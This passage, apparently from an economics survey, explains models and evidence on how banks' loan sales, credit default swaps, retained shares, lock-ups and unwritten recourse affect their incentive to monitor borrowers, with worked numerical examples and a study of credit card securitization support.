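Suppose the bank lends 1 to each of 100 borrowers, and upturns and downturns are equally likely. A successful loan repays 1.10 and a failed one repays nothing. All loans succeed in an upturn. In a downturn, 90 percent of monitored loans succeed, but only 60 percent of unmonitored loans do. Monitoring all the loans costs the bank 4, and the interest rate is zero. The pool then repays 110 in an upturn, and in a downturn it repays 99 if the bank has monitored and 66 if it hasn't.

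| What the bank has left after repaying its depositors | Upturn | Downturn, monitored | Downturn, unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the loans, with 9 of its own money and 91 of deposits | 19 | 8 | 0 |
| Sells the pool with a limited guarantee, with 3.5 of its own money and 96.5 of deposits | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Sells the pool with a full guarantee, with 3.5 of its own money and 96.5 of deposits | 13.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

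A bank that keeps its loans gains 8 from monitoring if there is a downturn, so its expected gain of 4 just covers the cost. The 19 it receives in an upturn does not depend on monitoring. The bank has to supply 9 for every 100 it lends, because with less of its own money in the loans it would gain too little from monitoring in a downturn to cover the cost.

In the second row, the bank sells the whole pool for 104.5, which is what a monitored pool is worth on average, and gives the buyers the right to return it for 90. The bank sets aside 90 in cash to back this promise. The buyers keep the pool if it repays 110 or 99. They return it if it repays only 66, and the bank then can't repay its depositors in full. The bank therefore gets 8 if there is an upturn or if it has monitored, and nothing if there is a downturn and it has not. Its expected gain from monitoring is still 4, but it needs only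 3.5 of its own money, so the same capital supports almost three times as much lending. Chiesa concludes that transferring risk can increase monitored lending, contrary to most earlier models.

This guarantee is nearly the reverse of a first-loss piece. The buyers bear the losses of an ordinary downturn, and the bank bears the much larger losses that happen only if it has not monitored. Ideally the bank would receive less than 8 in an upturn, to leave more of the reward for downturns, but then it could forgive some borrowers' debts in an upturn to make the pool look like a well-monitored one in a downturn.

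A guarantee with any return price between 74 and 99 works in this example. Below 74, a bank that had not monitored would still have something left after a downturn. Above 99, the bank pays out even when it has monitored, so it gains less from monitoring. In the third row, the bank guarantees the full 110, and its expected gain from monitoring falls to 1.25. It stops monitoring and makes an expected profit of 3.25, compared with 0.5 under the limited guarantee. The depositors bear the loss, because in a downturn the bank has only 66 to repay their 96.5.

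So an unregulated bank in this model wants to keep too much risk, whereas in most theories of loan sales it wants to keep too little. Depositors who foresee this will lend only as much as they would to a bank that keeps its loans. Chiesa's remedy is a capital requirement that rises with the size of the guarantee. In this example, it rises from 3.5 per 100 of loans when the guarantee is at the limit of 99 to 9 when the guarantee is full. The remedy requires a regulator who can measure the guarantee accurately.

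Chiesa's result depends on the pool's performance revealing whether the bank has monitored. If a severe enough recession could reduce a monitored pool to 66, a careful bank would sometimes lose everything, and the limited guarantee would be a weaker incentive. The result also does not apply if monitoring is just as useful in good times, because high repayments are then evidence of careful work as well as luck. She cites evidence that banks that transfer credit risk borrow more and make more business loans. This fits her model, but banks that were becoming less cautious would do the same.

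### Who controls the loan

So far the bank has kept the right to enforce the loan contract. *Laying off Credit Risk* (Parlour and Winton, 2010) compares selling the loan with buying a credit default swap. If the bank sells the loan, the buyer can enforce the covenants or threaten to demand repayment. If the bank buys a swap, it pays a fee to an insurer that covers its loss if the borrower defaults. The bank still owns and controls the loan, but it no longer has any reason to spend money on preventing a default.

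In the model, only some borrowers need monitoring, and after making the loans the bank learns which ones, but a buyer doesn't. Suppose half of the borrowers in the running example would succeed 95 percent of the time without monitoring, and the other half only 90 percent. A buyer who can't tell them apart gains an average of 0.015 per loan by monitoring, so it spends the 0.01 to monitor every loan. It pays 1.06 for a loan, and half of its monitoring is wasted. If the bank bought a swap instead, nobody would monitor, the fee would be 0.045, and the bank would end up with 1.055, so it sells the loan.

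If only one borrower in five needed monitoring, the buyer would gain 0.006 on average and would not monitor at all. The bank would get 1.064 from a sale or a swap, and lenders would lose 0.004 per loan on average because nobody would monitor the weak borrowers.

These cases assume that the bank wants to shed the risk of every loan. When holding risk is cheaper, the bank keeps the loans to sound borrowers and sells only the loans to weak ones. Buyers understand this and monitor exactly the loans that need it, but the bank bears the cost of holding the others. The next table shows how the outcome depends on the cost of holding risk and on the amount at risk, which is the promised repayment minus what the lender would recover in default. In the table, half of the borrowers need monitoring.

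| Amount at risk | Holding each unit of risk costs 0.06 | Holding each unit of risk costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.20 | Bank sells or insures every loan; nobody monitors | Bank sells or insures only weak loans; nobody monitors |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | Bank sells or insures every loan; nobody monitors | Bank sells only weak loans; buyers monitor them |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | Bank sells every loan; buyers monitor all of them | Bank sells only weak loans; buyers monitor them |
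| Over 0.50 | Bank sells every loan; buyers monitor all of them | Bank sells every loan; buyers monitor all of them |

Banks use only sales when enough is at risk for the buyer to monitor. They use both sales and swaps when nobody will monitor, because control of the loan is then worth nothing. When the cost of holding risk is between 0.025 and 0.05, the model sometimes allows more than one outcome.

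The table shows why some firms would borrow more than they need. In the left-hand column, no one monitors a firm with 0.35 at risk, so it gets worse loan terms. If it borrows enough to put slightly more than 0.40 at risk, the buyer will monitor it. Parlour and Winton find that the firm will borrow the extra amount when monitoring adds more value than it costs.

A borrower might also try to protect its relationship with its bank by forbidding the bank to sell the loan. In the model this can backfire, because the bank can still buy a swap, leaving the borrower with a lender that knows it well but has stopped monitoring it. Trading by other investors could have a similar effect. If they buy swaps on the firm for their own reasons, the swap market is active even when a sale would be better, and the bank prefers to buy a swap.

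Parlour and Winton's argument for loan sales applies only if the buyer gains control of the loan, which the buyer of a participation does not. A bank that sells a participation in the whole loan keeps control but no longer bears the losses, like a bank that has bought a credit default swap. Retaining a claim therefore matters more for loans sold this way than for loans whose buyers gain control.

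Buyers who gain control know less about the borrower, but strict covenants can help them by showing when to intervene. Drucker and Puri (2007) found in *On Loan Sales, Loan Contracting, and Lending Relationships* that the loans banks sell have more and tighter covenants than the loans they keep.

The evidence on swaps broadly fits the model. In a 2008 version of their paper, Parlour and Winton cite a study by Minton, Stulz and Williamson of US bank holding companies with at least $1 billion in assets. Only 18 to 20 of these companies used credit derivatives between 1999 and 2003, though those few held over 60 percent of the sample's assets. Banks that hedged their loans hedged the safer ones, as the model predicts, but they may have had little choice, because the swap market at first covered only highly rated borrowers. Ashcraft and Santos offer stronger evidence. They found that once swaps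 on their debt became available, the firms most likely to need monitoring paid more to borrow, while safe and transparent firms paid slightly less.

Swaps also weaken the reassurance that a retained share gives buyers, because nobody else can see whether the bank has bought a swap. An originator that keeps a third of the loan in the running example can insure that third and receive 0.367 whether or not the borrower defaults. It then has no reason to monitor, although it still appears to own the share.

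## Whether the originator can bind itself to hold on

The earlier sections assumed that the originator keeps its share until the loan matures, but a bank that is free to sell the share later may well do so. In the running example, one third of the loan is worth 0.347 to a bank that keeps it and monitors. The bank would get the same 0.347 by selling that third at the unmonitored price, which is 1.04 for the whole loan. If it values cash today even slightly more than later repayment, it sells. Buyers who foresee this will pay only the unmonitored price for the other two thirds, so the bank ends up no better off than if it had sold the whole loan on the first day.

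A larger share can be more credible. A bank with a share α gets 1.07α − 0.01 if it keeps the share and monitors, and 1.04α(1 + β) if it sells out, so it keeps the share only if

α ≥ 0.01 / (0.03 − 1.04β).

At β = 0.01, the rough figure given earlier for a one-year loan in the 1980s, the bank needs to hold 51 percent of the loan instead of 33 percent. Once β exceeds about 0.019, the bank would sell its entire stake even if it held the whole loan. The limit on β for a bank that could commit was 0.061.

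### Selling a little at a time

Hu and Varas (*Journal of Financial Economics*, 2025) study a bank that can trade its share of a loan at any time. Everyone can see how much the bank holds, and the loan comes due at an unpredictable date. The bank certifies the loan for outside investors by putting in its own money. The cost of monitoring varies, and the bank monitors only if the cost is at most αΔ(R − C), as before, but α is now the share the bank still holds when it decides whether to monitor.

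Suppose again that the cost of monitoring is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.02, so a bank that holds two thirds of the loan always monitors. Suppose also that the loan lasts a year on average and that funds cost the bank 1 percentage point a year more than they cost investors. If the bank could commit, it would do best to keep two thirds throughout. If it can't, the solution in Hu and Varas implies the following path for as long as the loan is outstanding.

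| | Bank's share | How often it would monitor | Price of the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 67% | Always | 1.059 |
| After about ten months | 46% | 69% of the time | 1.050 |
| After a further wait, a year on average | 0 | Never | 1.040 |

The bank sells about 2 percent of the loan each month until it holds 46 percent. It then waits for a random time and sells the rest. The bank would certainly monitor if the loan came due on the first day, but the price still starts below 1.07 because buyers know that the bank may hold much less when the loan does come due.

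If buyers believed that the bank would keep its two thirds, they would pay 1.07 for a further slice. That slice is worth only 1.07 / 1.01 = 1.059 to the bank, so the bank would sell and prove the buyers wrong. The bank is willing to wait only if the price is 1.059, and buyers offer that price only if they expect the bank to sell at exactly this speed. The bank therefore gains nothing from being able to trade. Its two thirds are worth 0.696 to it, the same as if it could not sell them.

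At 46 percent, the bank would do as well by selling out at 1.040 as by holding on. It cannot sell out on a date that buyers can predict, because nobody would pay 1.050 the day before the price fell to 1.040, so the final sale comes at a random moment.

The bank loses little by being unable to commit in this example. The total of what buyers pay and what the bank's stake is worth to it is 1.053 if the bank can commit, 1.050 if it can't, and 1.040 if it sells everything at the start. The bank sells quickly here because monitoring adds only 0.03 to a loan that is worth 1.04 without it. In the special case that Hu and Varas solve in full, an unmonitored borrower always fails. At the same cost of funds, the bank would then sell only 1 percent of its remaining share each year and would never sell all of it. In practice, banks sell loans much faster.

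### The monopolist who keeps cutting the price

Hu and Varas compare the bank to a monopolist selling a durable good, whose problem Ronald Coase described in 1972. Suppose one customer would pay 100 for a machine and another would pay 40. A seller who could commit to a price of 100 would earn 100. But once the first customer has bought, the seller will want to cut the price to 40 to reach the second. A patient first customer will wait for the cut, and the seller will earn only 80 by selling both machines at 40.

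The bank is in the monopolist's position, selling claims on the borrower. Each sale makes monitoring less likely and so lowers the value of every claim, including those already sold. The bank bears this loss only on the claims it still holds, so the loss deters it less as it sells more.

For example, suppose a bank can sell on two dates and values a payment 1 percent less for each date it has to wait. A bank that still owned the whole loan on the later date would sell a third of it, keep two thirds, and always monitor. If it had already sold a third on the earlier date, it would sell again, keep only 43 percent, and monitor 65 percent of the time. Buyers on the earlier date anticipate this, so they pay 1.06 instead of 1.07.

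The monopolist can avoid this problem by renting the machine out instead of selling it. It then has no reason to cut the rent to attract the second customer, because it would have to cut the first customer's rent too. Short-term debt can work the same way for a bank.

### Borrowing against the loan instead of selling it

The alternative in Hu and Varas is a bank that makes the whole loan itself and raises money from investors through short-term debt. A failed loan repays nothing in their model, so a bank that holds a share α and owes D keeps αR − D if the borrower succeeds and nothing otherwise. It therefore monitors only if the cost is at most Δ(αR − D).

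Selling and borrowing weaken the bank's incentive to monitor equally. If a borrower owes 1.10, a bank that sells 20 percent of the loan is left with 0.88 when the borrower succeeds, and so is a bank that keeps the whole loan and owes 0.22. The choice between selling and borrowing makes no difference when the bank can commit to its position. The same is true if the bank can trade on only one date before the loan matures, because nobody has to worry about what it will do afterwards.

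With two trading dates, it does matter whether the bank can borrow against the loan or only sell it. A buyer on the earlier date must hold part of the loan until it matures and loses money if the bank sells more on the later date, while a lender is repaid on the later date before the bank trades again. In the two-date example above, the bank can keep the whole loan on the earlier date and borrow 1.053 against it. On the later date it sells a third for 0.357, and its owners put in the remaining 0.696, which is what the other two thirds are worth to them. The bank gets 1.053 this way and at most 1.044 if it can only sell.

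When the bank can trade all the time, the interest rate on its debt deters it from selling. Creditors lend for a very short period and charge for the risk of default over that period. If the bank sells part of the loan, they see that it has less reason to monitor and charge more on all of its debt from then on. The bank borrows until another 1 of debt saves it 0.01 in funding costs and loses it 0.01 through weaker monitoring. An extra 1 of promised loan repayments strengthens its incentive to monitor exactly as much as an extra 1 of debt weakens it, so keeping a part of the loan that promises 100 gains the bank about 1 through stronger monitoring. If the borrower succeeds 80 percent of the time, that part is worth 80 on average, and holding it costs the bank only about 0.8. The bank therefore keeps the whole loan, and would gradually buy back any part it did not own.

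The debt can be small. In Hu and Varas's numerical example, where the bank's funds cost 1 percent more than investors' funds, the bank owes about 0.03 against a project that returns 2.

### When short-term debt does not help

Borrowing binds the bank to keep its loan only if the creditors are well informed and can reprice the debt as soon as the bank's holdings change. Long-term debt does not bind it, because a creditor who is repaid only when the loan matures is in the same position as a buyer of the loan, and the bank still sells gradually. Issuing shares does not bind it either, unless the bank can commit to continually buying them all back and reissuing them.

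Deposit insurance and government guarantees weaken the deterrent to selling, because creditors who expect the government to repay them have little reason to charge more when the bank sells. If the government covers enough of the interest that compensates creditors for default risk, the bank in the model goes back to selling its loans. Hu and Varas therefore think their theory fits shadow banks, which lend without taking insured deposits, better than ordinary commercial banks. But if the bank sets aside its own money to repay creditors after a failure, it still bears the cost of monitoring too little, and it keeps its loans.

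Earlier theories of short-term debt rely on the threat of a run, in which depositors who doubt the bank rush to withdraw before others do. In Hu and Varas's model, creditors share equally in a failure, so they have no reason to rush, and only the price of the debt disciplines the bank. Guennewig and Mitkov (2025) revisit the best-known run-based theory, by Diamond and Rajan, and also conclude that banks can do their job without being prone to runs. They give government guarantees as one reason banks fund themselves with deposits anyway. If so, the guarantees that make deposits attractive to banks also stop them from disciplining the bank.

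Hu and Varas also leave out a drawback of short-term debt. Huberman and Repullo (2013), in *Moral Hazard and Debt Maturity*, find that short-term debt can restrain a bank from taking too much risk but can also force the bank to liquidate assets it would be better to keep. Hu and Varas assume that no value is lost when a bank fails, and they say that including such a loss would change the size of their results but not the direction.

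Borrowers with enough money of their own do not always prefer the bank that holds on to its loans, even though they can raise more from it, because it may monitor them more than they would like. The bank that sells gradually monitors more closely at first, because it has no debt to weaken its incentive, and less closely later.

### Lock-ups and minimum holdings

A lock-up is a promise not to sell for a fixed period. A longer one helps more, though each extra month adds less than the one before. In the example with the table, buyers pay 1.059 for the loan at the start if the bank can sell immediately, 1.064 if it must hold its two thirds for six months, 1.066 if it must hold them for a year, and 1.07 if the lock-up is permanent. The bank gains nothing directly, since its stake is worth 0.696 to it in every case, but the higher price lets the borrower raise more. The borrower also loses some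 private benefits because the bank monitors for longer. In the case Hu and Varas solve in full, the extra money outweighs this loss, and the best lock-up lasts until the loan matures.

A minimum holding works less well. Dodd-Frank sets the minimum at 5 percent, although in 2018 a US appeals court exempted managers of collateralized loan obligations, which are funds that buy corporate loans. If the bank in the example had to keep 5 percent, it would sell at the same speed as before, stop at 51 percent instead of 46, and later drop to 5 percent, where it rarely monitors. The loan would be slightly safer after the final sale than without the rule, but the bank would reach that sale sooner, so buyers would pay the same 1.059 on the first day.

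Hu and Varas say that a lock-up and a minimum holding both let a borrower raise more at the outset. In this example, a minimum holding does so only if it is above about 36 percent. A lock-up keeps the bank's share at a level where it monitors well, whereas a low minimum only limits how far that share can fall.

### When gradual selling is the best contract

Gryglewicz and colleagues also model a lender that sells its share gradually, but their lender agrees to this with investors at the start and can commit to a schedule of payments. The lender screens the borrower once, before making the loan, and monitors for as long as the loan lasts. Investors cannot see either activity, and both reduce the rate at which the loan defaults.

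Let W be the value to the lender of everything it still expects to receive from the loan, which it loses if the borrower defaults. If monitoring with intensity a costs ½φa² a year, the lender chooses a = W / φ, so its monitoring depends only on its stake at that moment. Screening affects default for the whole life of the loan, so the incentive to screen depends on the stake at every later date. If screening with intensity q costs ½κq², the lender chooses q = V / κ, where V is the sum of W over the life of the loan. Later dates count less in V because the lender is impatient and the loan may have defaulted by then.

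Each incentive on its own leads to a simple contract. If only monitoring is hidden, the lender's task is the same every day, and under the best contract the lender holds a constant share until the loan defaults. If only screening is hidden, the lender keeps the whole loan until a set date and then sells it all at once. This resembles the single delayed payment that Hartman-Glaser and his co-authors found for mortgage lenders.

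When screening and monitoring are both hidden, the lender starts with a larger stake than monitoring requires, and the excess gradually disappears. The excess rewards screening, and a stake held later rewards it less efficiently. If the lender discounts the future at 10 percent a year and investors do not discount it at all, a promise to let the lender hold a stake ten years from now motivates screening only 37 percent as much as letting it hold the stake today, for the same combined cost to lender and investors. The contract therefore puts the excess near the beginning, and the lender sells fastest early on.

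How much of the loan the lender keeps in the long run depends on whether monitoring is worth its cost. The long-run value of its stake is the value of the loan minus (γ − r)φ, where γ and r are the rates at which the lender and the investors discount the future. In the baseline example, the loan is worth about 1.1, the gap in discount rates is 0.1 and φ is 9, so the stake is worth about 0.2. If the gap rises to 0.18 and φ to 11, the formula gives a negative number, so the lender eventually sells everything. In that case, it starts with about 20 percent of the loan and sells all of that within about a year.

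### What the initial share reveals

The theory implies that a lender's initial share is an unreliable guide to how well it monitors. Gryglewicz and colleagues find that a higher initial share goes with more screening but can go with either more or less monitoring, because the lender may sell quickly afterwards. The share the lender holds at the time is a better guide to monitoring.

Some of the other predictions are less obvious:

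- Lenders sell loans to riskier borrowers faster.
- On loans with a short maturity, lenders keep more at first and sell it faster. They screen less, because a default avoided several years from now is worth nothing to them if the loan has already matured.
- A credit rating that reveals how well the lender screened the borrower leads to more screening but less monitoring, because the lender no longer needs a large stake to prove that it screened.
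- When one firm screens and another monitors, as often happens with mortgages, both do less. Each needs a stake, and a larger stake for one leaves less for the other.

A lender that sells out early may still have screened and monitored enough to delay default. In one example, the lender sells its whole stake within about a year, yet screening and monitoring together lengthen the expected time to default by more than 15 percent. Monitoring alone accounts for about 4 percent. The result depends on the lender discounting the future at 25 percent a year while investors discount it at 5 percent, and the paper treats it as a corner case. Loans that lenders sell completely could even perform better than loans they keep, if the lenders who sell have low screening costs and high monitoring costs.

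### Why the two models disagree

The models differ in whether the lender can commit and whether it screens. Hu and Varas leave screening out. Without screening, the lender in Gryglewicz and colleagues' model would hold a constant share rather than sell gradually.

Even in Hu and Varas, a falling share would not prove that something had gone wrong. They also work out what a planner would choose if it could dictate the bank's share but not its monitoring. In the case they solve in full, the share the planner chooses moves towards one half over time, and it falls if the borrower loses little private benefit when monitored. The planner changes the share because the bank and the borrower are impatient and the investors are not, so it gives more weight to investors at later dates.

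Buyers in both models foresee the sales and pay accordingly, so a fall in the lender's share is not enough to tell the models apart. The effects of a lock-up or a credit rating would be more informative. A lock-up raises the value of the loan in Hu and Varas's main case but would lower it in Gryglewicz and colleagues' model, because the lender would have to hold a costly stake after the stake was no longer needed to reward screening. A credit rating should slow the sales if they serve to reward screening, but should make no difference if the lender sells because it cannot commit.

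Gryglewicz and colleagues also solve a version of their model without commitment and find a pattern much like Hu and Varas's. The lender starts with the whole loan and sells gradually until its share reaches a threshold, waits for a random time, and then sells the rest. They conclude that commitment makes little difference to how the sales respond to risk or the cost of capital, provided the threshold is below 100 percent of the loan.

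At the model's baseline values, a lender that could not commit to keeping a stake would sell the whole loan on the first day and neither screen nor monitor, while one that could commit would keep a stake for as long as the loan lasted. Without commitment, the lender sells gradually only if 2φ(γ − r)(Λ + r − q) is below 1, where γ − r is the gap in discount rates, q is the level of screening and Λ is the rate at which the loan would default without any effort by the lender. With the baseline φ = 9, γ = 0.1, r = 0 and Λ = 1, this expression equals 1.8 for a lender that does not screen and stays above 1.3 even at the highest level of screening the model allows. For the lender to sell gradually, the gap in discount rates would have to be below about 5.6 percentage points, instead of 10, without screening, and below about 7.3 with maximum screening.

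Gryglewicz and colleagues suggest that repeat business can commit a lender to its schedule, since investors can refuse to buy more loans from a lender that sells early. Their argument, like Hu and Varas's, requires investors to know what the lender really holds, which hidden credit default swaps would prevent.

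## Unwritten promises to take bad loans back

A bank that cannot bind itself to keep a share of a loan can instead promise to cover the buyers' losses. If it must pay when the borrower defaults, it has a reason to prevent the default even after selling the whole loan. Recourse is the buyer's claim on the seller for these losses. It can be explicit, meaning a contract term that a court would enforce, or implicit, meaning an unwritten expectation that the seller will buy back or support loans that go bad.

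### Why the promise stays out of the contract

Accounting rules make a written promise to take bad loans back expensive. Under the American rules of the time, described in *What Is the Value of Recourse to Asset Backed Securities?* (Higgins and Mason, 2003), loans sold with a written guarantee stayed on the seller's balance sheet, and the seller still had to hold capital against them.

The rule required full capital against sold loans even if the bank promised in writing to cover only part of the buyers' losses. Suppose a bank must hold 8 of capital for every 100 of loans. If it sells 100 of loans and promises in writing to cover a sixth of the buyers' losses, it has shed most of the risk but still needs the full 8. If it promises nothing in writing but the buyers expect it to cover a sixth, it needs no capital against those loans unless a supervisor notices. The rule therefore gave banks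 a reason to leave the guarantee out of the contract, whether or not they meant to pay.

Gorton and Pennacchi suspected that banks were making unwritten promises to take bad loans back. The standard participation contract had not changed for at least fifty years, so it could not explain why buyers suddenly wanted these loans in the 1980s. Any new terms had to be unwritten. Banks did sometimes repurchase loans they had sold, although the contract did not require it.

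### A guarantee in place of a share

In Gorton and Pennacchi's model, the bank sells a fraction b of the loan and implicitly guarantees a fraction g of any shortfall on the part it sold. It can pay only if it is solvent when the loan matures, which happens with probability s. The bank bears 1 − b of a loss through the part it kept, and an expected bgs through the guarantee. Its total exposure is therefore

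1 − b(1 − gs).

In the running example, the bank monitors only if its exposure is at least one third. A bank that sells 80 percent of the loan and promises nothing has only 20 percent exposure, so it does not monitor. If the bank is almost certain to be solvent (s = 0.98), guaranteeing about 17 percent of the buyers' shortfall raises its exposure to one third. A default costs the buyers 0.48, of which the bank repays about 0.08, so the bank is again 0.20 worse off when the borrower defaults.

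The next table gives the smallest guarantee that makes the bank monitor.

| Fraction of the loan sold | Seller solvent 98% of the time | Seller solvent 50% of the time | Seller solvent 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 80% | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 26% | 52% | No guarantee is enough |
| 100% | 34% | 67% | No guarantee is enough |

A financially weak seller must promise more to have the same reason to monitor. If it is weak enough, even a full guarantee gives it too little reason, because it expects to be bankrupt by the time it would have to pay. A retained share has the same weakness in practice, since a bank that expects to fail cares little about any of its loans, but a buyer with a promise also depends on the seller for payment.

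The guarantee lets the bank raise more cash. Buyers pay 0.856 for 80 percent of a monitored loan and about 0.004 more for the guarantee, so the bank receives 0.86 instead of the 0.713 it gets when it keeps a third of the loan. If the bank values cash today at 1.03, it gains an extra 0.0044 per loan.

Gorton and Pennacchi assume that a guarantee also carries a cost k(g), the expected trouble with regulators, which grows with the size of the promise. In the running example, the bank would rather keep a third of the loan than give a guarantee if that cost exceeded 0.0044. In their full model, where the bank can vary how closely it monitors, a guarantee lets it sell more of the loan without passing on more risk. At a given yield to buyers, a bank that would sell 50 percent of a loan without a guarantee would sell 60 percent if gs were one sixth.

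Two assumptions make the guarantee look safer than it is. The first is that the bank's solvency is unrelated to the loan's performance. Buyers need the bank to be solvent when the borrower defaults, but a recession can ruin both. Suppose the bank is solvent 98 percent of the time overall but only half the time when its borrowers are defaulting. A guarantee of 17 percent then leaves the bank with an exposure of about 27 percent, and it stops monitoring.

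The model also assumes that a solvent bank pays. But the promise is unwritten, so a bank that can pay may refuse. If buyers think a solvent bank will refuse half the time, the guarantee has to be twice as large.

### What one bank's loan sales reveal

An unwritten guarantee does not appear in the contract, so Gorton and Pennacchi looked for its effects on prices and on the share of each loan sold. They used the 872 sales by one large bank described earlier. The bank sold 76 percent of a loan on average. It sold the whole loan in 512 cases and only part of it in the other 360, and the averages imply that it kept more than half of those 360 loans on average.

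If buyers relied on a guarantee, they should have demanded a higher yield when the bank was more likely to fail. Gorton and Pennacchi inferred the probability of failure from the bank's share price and found that yields rose with it, but the effect was not statistically significant. The test had little chance of finding a significant effect because the bank's probability of failing before a loan matured averaged 0.005 percent and never exceeded 1.7 percent in the sample. Even buyers who relied entirely on the guarantee had little reason to adjust the price.

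In the same regression, buyers received only about a quarter of the extra interest that a riskier borrower paid. Buyers would accept this if they thought the bank was bearing most of the risk, but also if the bank had simply charged the riskier borrower a larger margin.

Gorton and Pennacchi then estimated the model, first assuming that the bank guaranteed every loan equally and then letting the guarantee vary. The table gives their results for the version in which shareholders want 7 points more than the market rate. As a rough guide, if an estimate is smaller than twice its standard error, the true value could easily be zero.

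| What they estimated | Sales used | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction guaranteed, if equal for all loans | 872 | 0.81 | 73 |
| How closely the fraction sold follows the model (theory: 1) | 872 | 1.30 | 0.78 |
| The same, for loans sold only in part and with varying guarantees | 360 | −0.007 | 0.054 |

A guaranteed fraction has to lie between 0 and 1, so a standard error of 73 means the data contain no information about it. When Gorton and Pennacchi let the guarantee differ between loans, the average estimate was negative, which would mean that buyers were insuring the bank. They concluded that there was little reason to believe the bank was giving guarantees, but the estimates are equally compatible with a large guarantee and with none. An earlier study of theirs, which used yields averaged across several banks, had found very weak evidence of guarantees.

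The model's prediction about the retained share held up better. In the model, the bank sells less of a loan when buyers demand a higher yield, because it has to reassure them. Across all 872 sales, the fraction sold followed this prediction about as closely as the theory says it should, but the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. It disappears in the last row, which covers the 360 loans of which the bank kept part, although the varying guarantee in that estimate makes the two rows hard to compare. Any support for the prediction therefore seems to come from the choice between selling the whole loan and keeping some of it. The bank kept about 4.5 percentage points more of a loan for each extra 30 days of maturity, but it did not keep significantly more of loans to borrowers with lower ratings.

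These loans were unlikely to carry guarantees in any case, because banks had little to gain by offering them. Under Gorton and Pennacchi's assumptions about funding costs, a bank that sold three quarters of a $10 million loan for 28 days would gain roughly $700 by guaranteeing a tenth of the buyers' losses. Even a very small risk of annoying a regulator would deter it. The average loan sold in the wider market at that time ran for about a year, so the gain there would have been more than ten times as large.

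### Whether buyers could see the monitoring

If buyers can check the bank's monitoring, the bank doesn't need to keep a share of the loan or promise to take it back. Buyers could pay the bank for monitoring and refuse to pay if it had done none. The bank would then monitor as closely as if it had kept the whole loan, however much of the loan it had sold.

Gorton and Pennacchi thought this had become possible. Computers and telecommunications had made it much cheaper to collect and send financial information, and institutions had gained more from this than individuals. More than three quarters of loan buyers were other banks, mostly foreign banks and smaller domestic ones, which could recognize competent credit work. Gorton and Pennacchi also pointed to the market for junk bonds, the debt of riskier firms, which requires investors to judge borrowers for themselves. New issues grew from less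 than $1.5 billion a year before 1981 to more than $30 billion in 1986, and institutions held three quarters of outstanding junk bonds by the end of 1988.

Gorton and Pennacchi tested the idea on the 334 loans whose borrowers had a commercial paper rating, a grade for a firm's short-term debt. The fraction of a loan that a bank sells should affect how much the bank monitors it only if buyers cannot see the monitoring. They used the rating as a rough measure of how much a loan stood to gain from monitoring, and estimated a coefficient that should equal 1 if monitoring is hidden and 0 if it is visible.

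Gorton and Pennacchi estimate the coefficient at −0.66, with a standard error of 10. They correctly read this as no evidence that monitoring was hidden, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish 0 from 1. A second coefficient that should also have been 1 was 0.37, with a standard error of only 0.06, so the model did not fit these loans well. They suggest that perhaps buyers could partly observe the bank's monitoring.

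The test also left out the 538 sales where the question mattered most, those of loans to unrated borrowers. A commercial paper rating is public information about the borrower, so buyers of loans to rated borrowers had less need of the bank's diligence. Checking that the bank monitors also costs more when there are more buyers. In the running example, monitoring adds 0.02 net of its cost, so if ten buyers each spent 0.003 on checking, they would spend 0.03 in total, more than the monitoring adds.

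Gorton and Pennacchi published the paper in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 1995 with a somewhat different emphasis. The abstract still describes a model of loan sales with implicit terms and a test for those terms on the same sort of sample, but unlike the abstract of the 1990 working paper, it doesn't mention technological progress.

### Credit card banks that paid up

The clearest evidence of implicit recourse comes from credit card securitization, where investors could watch sellers keep promises they had never written down.

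A card bank (the sponsor) sells its customers' balances to a trust, which pays for them by issuing securities. Card balances are repaid within months, while the securities last for years, so the trust uses the repayments to buy new balances from the same bank. This continues until a date fixed in advance. If defaults rise too far or the pool's income falls too low before then, the trust has to stop buying and start repaying investors, which is called early amortization.

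Early amortization protects investors but can ruin the bank, because customers keep using their cards and the bank must now fund the new balances itself. Suppose a bank with $10 billion of assets and $1 billion of capital has sold another $10 billion of balances. If $5 billion comes back onto its balance sheet, its capital ratio falls from 10 to 6.7 percent, below the 8 percent minimum. Some card banks were far more exposed. Higgins and Mason calculate that AT&T's bank managed card loans, including those it had sold, equal to about 265 times the assets on its balance sheet.

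A search of news reports from 1987 to 2001 found 17 occasions on which a sponsor supported a weakening pool. The sponsors were ten credit card banks, and the securities they supported were worth about $35.5 billion.

| What the sponsor did | How it helped the investors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added better accounts to the pool | Fewer defaults on average | Sears, September 1991 |
| Sold new balances to the trust below face value | The trust collected more than it had paid | Mercantile, February 1996 |
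| Added to the protection against losses | A thicker cushion ahead of the investors | Banc One, March 1997 |
| Gave up its fee for servicing the loans | More of the pool's income went to investors | First Union, February 1997 |

In other cases the sponsor persuaded investors to relax the conditions that would have started early amortization. First Union supported its trusts three times within a year.

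Only two card securitizations in the period went into early amortization without support, and the sponsors of both, Republic Bank in Delaware and Southeast Bank, failed. Investors were still repaid in full because early amortization worked as intended. But an unwritten promise of support would have been tested hardest in these two cases, and neither bank was able to keep one.

Higgins and Mason found that a bank's shares tended to rise when it supported its pool, even though the support showed investors that the bank had liabilities it had not reported. Over the day of the news and the next, the sponsors' shares rose by an average of 1 percent more than the market's movements would have predicted, and the effect was positive in 10 of 14 events. Shares in other card banks rose by 0.66 percent. Higgins and Mason's explanation is that a bank that can afford to support its pool reveals that its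 troubles are temporary. The sponsors had done worse than comparable firms beforehand, and their performance improved afterwards.

The sample is small, and Higgins and Mason caution that their results hold only for banks that needed to provide support and did so. They found most events through announcements that a rating agency had confirmed its rating after a period of weak performance. A rescue that failed to save the rating would have been harder to find this way, which may partly explain why the results look so favorable.

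When sponsors returned to the market, they mostly sold new securities on the same terms as before, but they took longer to return. The gap between issues around a support event was over four times the usual gap. For similar card banks that had not provided support, it was about 2.3 times the usual gap, or about 1.5 times without one extreme case. Sears waited 411 days after one event and AT&T waited 317. Higgins and Mason interpret the delay as a penalty that investors impose, though a sponsor with a weak pool might also choose to wait.

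### Why a formal stake was not enough

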